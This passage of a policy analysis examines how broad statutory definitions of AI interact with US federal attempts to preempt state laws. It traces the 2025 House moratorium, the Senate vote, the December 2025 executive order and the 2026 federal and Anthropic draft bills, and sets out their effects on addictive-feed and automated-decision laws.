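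| Any feed, user known to be under 16 | Risk assessment | Risk assessment |

The state's Office of Administrative Law approved the package on 22 September 2025 (CPPA, *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology, and Insurance Regulations*), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A business that starts selling or sharing data now must assess the risks first, while one that was already doing so has until 31 December 2027 to complete its assessment. The first submissions to the agency are due by 1 April 2028 (CPPA, *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*, 2025). The notice and opt-out duties for automated decisions start on 1 January 2027.

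The agency has said that it may revisit both the technology definition and the list of significant decisions, and IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, quotes a board member saying that "nothing is written in stone". To restore the advertising opt-out, the board would only have to put advertising back among the covered uses, because the agency considers that the ad delivery system already meets the current technology definition.

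## When a broad definition is used to block state laws

In May 2025, the US House of Representatives voted to bar every state for ten years from enforcing rules on automated decisions. California's privacy agency was cutting back its own such rules at the time. In a federal law that forbids state regulation, a broad definition of AI protects fewer people, contrary to what its supporters usually assume, because any system that meets the definition is exempt from state law.

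### The moratorium's definitions

The ban was section 43201 of *HR 1*, the budget bill that President Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. The version the House passed barred states and cities from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce.

| Term | Meaning in the House bill |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | The existing federal definition, based on the OECD's 2019 wording |
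| AI model | A software component that implements AI and uses "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques" to turn inputs into outputs |
| AI system | Any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs "in whole or in part" on AI |
| Automated decision system | A process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that issues a score, classification or recommendation "to materially influence or replace human decision making" |

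The last definition is almost the same as the one New York City's hiring law uses to decide which employers must audit their tools. The House used it to decide which tools states and cities could not regulate.

The neural feed ranker is an AI system under this text. So is the ad delivery system, because "in part" covers an auction that relies on a learned prediction. The regression feed ranker also qualifies, and the phrase "statistical modeling" removes most of the doubt that regression raises in the EU. A platform might also argue that its rankers are automated decision systems because they score every post, but it would then have to name the human decision that the score influences. It can rely on the term "AI system" instead, which does not require a human decision.

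A pure newest-first feed probably falls outside all three terms. A learned spam filter in front of it would bring the whole feed inside.

### Which state laws would have fallen

The House bill let states keep enforcing provisions that carry a criminal penalty. That exception would not have covered California's and New York's addictive-feed laws, Colorado's 2024 act or New York City's hiring law, which all rely on civil enforcement.

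To qualify for the other exemption, a law had to meet three conditions. Its primary purpose and effect had to be to remove obstacles to AI or speed up its adoption. It could not impose requirements on design, documentation, liability and the like, unless federal law imposed them or a generally applicable law treated comparable software the same way. Any fee had to be reasonable and based on cost.

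The second condition alone might have saved an addictive-feed law such as California's SB 976, which applies equally to learned rankers and handwritten rules. But the House's exemption also required a law to exist mainly to help AI spread, and no law restricting feeds does. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) lists generally applicable laws as a separate exemption. A court might well have agreed, since the wording about those laws would otherwise have had almost no effect. That argument would not have helped Colorado's 2024 act, which applied only to AI.

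A court could also have let California enforce SB 976 only against software outside the definitions. The state could then have regulated handwritten ranking rules but not neural rankers, so a platform could have avoided the law by replacing its handwritten rules with a neural ranker.

### The warnings and the Senate vote

Techdirt's *The House GOP Quietly Slipped In An AI Law* (2025) raised the problem two days after the text came out, although the technology blog thinks most state laws on children's online safety are unconstitutional. The article argued that the tools these laws require, such as age-estimation software, are themselves automated decision systems. That argument is a little weak, because a law that makes a platform use a tool does not obviously restrict the tool. The addictive-feed laws were more likely to be blocked, since they directly limit what a ranker may do.

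Forty state attorneys general of both parties wrote to Congress that month. According to StateScoop, they said states had acted on data privacy and social media because Congress had not, and complained that the bill would remove state laws without replacing them. Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) describes a protest letter from 260 Republican state legislators, 259 Democrats and one independent.

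The bill had passed the House by 215 votes to 214. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* notes that the criminal-penalty exemption was a late addition. Senate Republicans then made the ban a condition of federal broadband money, and at the end of June they shortened it to five years. Built In's *What Trump’s ‘Big, Beautiful Bill’ Means for AI Regulation* reports that the Senate's parliamentarian had accepted the funding condition as a budget matter.

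Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn negotiated the five-year version, which added exceptions for generally applicable state laws, including those on child online safety, deceptive business practices and the use of a person's voice or likeness. But these laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A company that makes its money from personalised ranking would call SB 976 an undue burden. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, thought the test could still threaten almost any state rule on technology and safety.

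Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day because she wanted Congress to pass its own protections first, including the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which she had sponsored. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision, and McDermott Will & Emery's *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act* confirms that the law Trump signed three days later did not contain it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because senators who favoured a pause, including Cruz, also voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed.

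### The argument for one national rule

Supporters of an override have a good practical argument. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* puts the number of AI bills enacted or pending in states and localities at about 1,000. A large platform runs much the same ranking software nationwide, but its lawyers have to work out whether that software is AI in Texas, automated decision-making technology in Colorado and an addictive feed in California. Even states that copy each other's laws end up with differences, and California and New York set different deadlines for reporting a safety incident. A company the size of Meta can absorb the legal costs much more easily than a small competitor can.

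Some opponents of the moratorium accepted part of this. Colorado's attorney general wrote in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress* that Congress would ideally pass a framework with clear guardrails and let state attorneys general enforce it. The two sides could therefore have agreed on a national rule, but they disagreed about whether Congress should remove the states' rules before it had written any of its own.

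Overriding state laws is easiest to justify when federal duties cover the same ground. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state laws on hiring, lending and feeds without creating federal duties in any of those areas.

### The executive order of December 2025

Republican leaders tried again in November to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, but Congress left the ban out. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025) announced a letter opposing the plan. According to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025), the letter mostly cited harms from newer systems, including scams, delusional chatbot output and AI tools that engage children inappropriately.

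On 11 December 2025, Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, but the order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and officials to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws were listed. It also asked the president's advisers to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws.

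The order does not define AI or a state AI law, so officials can decide whether a feed law counts. Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions* lists the order's exemptions, which include child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the law that the advisers were to draft, so they do not stop the Justice Department from suing over a child-safety law, although the department would presumably be reluctant to.

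The order was aimed mainly at state laws on automated decisions. It probably added to the pressure on Colorado to replace its 2024 AI act, though the governor had wanted changes from the start.

Tech Policy Press' *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump’s Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities* calls the pledge to protect children a political concession after the two failures in Congress, and argues that the White House framework published in March 2026 broke it. Even if Congress fully honoured the pledge, it would protect only state rules for minors. California could still limit a 15-year-old's feed, but no exemption would cover a state that wanted to let adults opt out of ranking or to restore California's lost opt-out from behavioural advertising.

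### The federal proposals of 2026

In June 2026 the White House offered Congress a package that would block state AI laws in return for KOSA, the NO FAKES Act (a bill against unauthorised digital copies of people) and federal age verification (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). Blackburn had asked for this sequence a year earlier, and KOSA deals with personalised recommendations to minors. The trade would therefore replace some state feed laws with a federal rule, but it would block Colorado's rules on jobs and loans without replacing them.

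That same month Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), defines an AI model as the set of weights in a mathematical function, where a machine-learning process has calculated the weights from data. Both a logistic regression and a chatbot fit that definition. But the section on state laws is headed "Federalization of State laws regulating artificial intelligence model development", and "development" is a narrower idea. SB 976 restricts how a platform uses a ranker on minors, whoever built it. A state rule on how much a feed may reward comments would be even further from model development, because staff at X set such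 weights by hand.

The draft's safety duties apply only to frontier models, with the same computation threshold as California's SB 53. If the override applied to every AI model, it would block state rules on training small models that have no federal duties. The override in the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, is closer in scope to the federal duties. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the Act would override state laws that govern "frontier AI", including SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but not child-safety laws.

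Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had also been circulating a draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights. Hashim adds that it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

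| Proposal | What it would block | Addictive-feed laws | Decision laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| House text, May 2025 | Nearly all state regulation of AI and automated decision systems | Probably blocked | Blocked |
| Senate deal, June 2025 | The same, in states that take broadband money | Safe only without an "undue" burden | Blocked if they single out AI |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Nothing directly; lawsuits and lost funding | Probably safe | Main target |
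| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | State laws on frontier AI | Safe | Mostly safe |
| Anthropic draft, October 2026 | State laws on disclosure, evaluation and incidents at frontier developers | Safe | Mostly safe |

State laws on feeds can overlap with rules on frontier AI. Suppose a state required X to explain to adults how it ranks the posts in their feeds, and X's ranker ran on a frontier model such as Grok. X could argue that this was a state law on public disclosure about frontier AI. The state would answer that the law regulated the feed, whatever model produced it, and the state would probably win.

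### Who wanted broad wording

Businesses that want a narrow definition of AI when it determines their duties have a reason to want a broad one when it determines which state laws are blocked. A lender operating in both the EU and the US would benefit most if regression did not count as AI under EU law but did count as an automated decision system under a US federal law that overrides state laws.

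The documents do not show any organisation asking for both a narrow definition in AI regulation and a broad one in the moratorium on state laws. The banks' and insurers' papers concern EU law, and the US Chamber of Commerce's request for a narrower test concerns Colorado's rules. House Republicans put the broad definition in the moratorium, and a company could support the moratorium without having asked for that wording. Consumer groups had the opposite incentive. Consumer Reports called the House text "incredibly broad preemption" and listed bias checks on high-risk systems among the state rules at risk. Its objection to a broad ban on state laws is compatible with wanting a broad definition in the laws themselves.

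*Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the company told Congress in June 2026 to leave state rules alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Anthropic's own draft bill then proposed to override some of those rules. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, replied to critics that the company had held the same position since 2024 and wanted any override to be "narrow, even scalpel-like". He promised to revise the wording so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement at length and responds that the draft was not the very strong federal standard that Anthropic had made its condition. They disagree about how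 much federal regulation would justify an override. The draft left laws on children's feeds and discrimination to the states.
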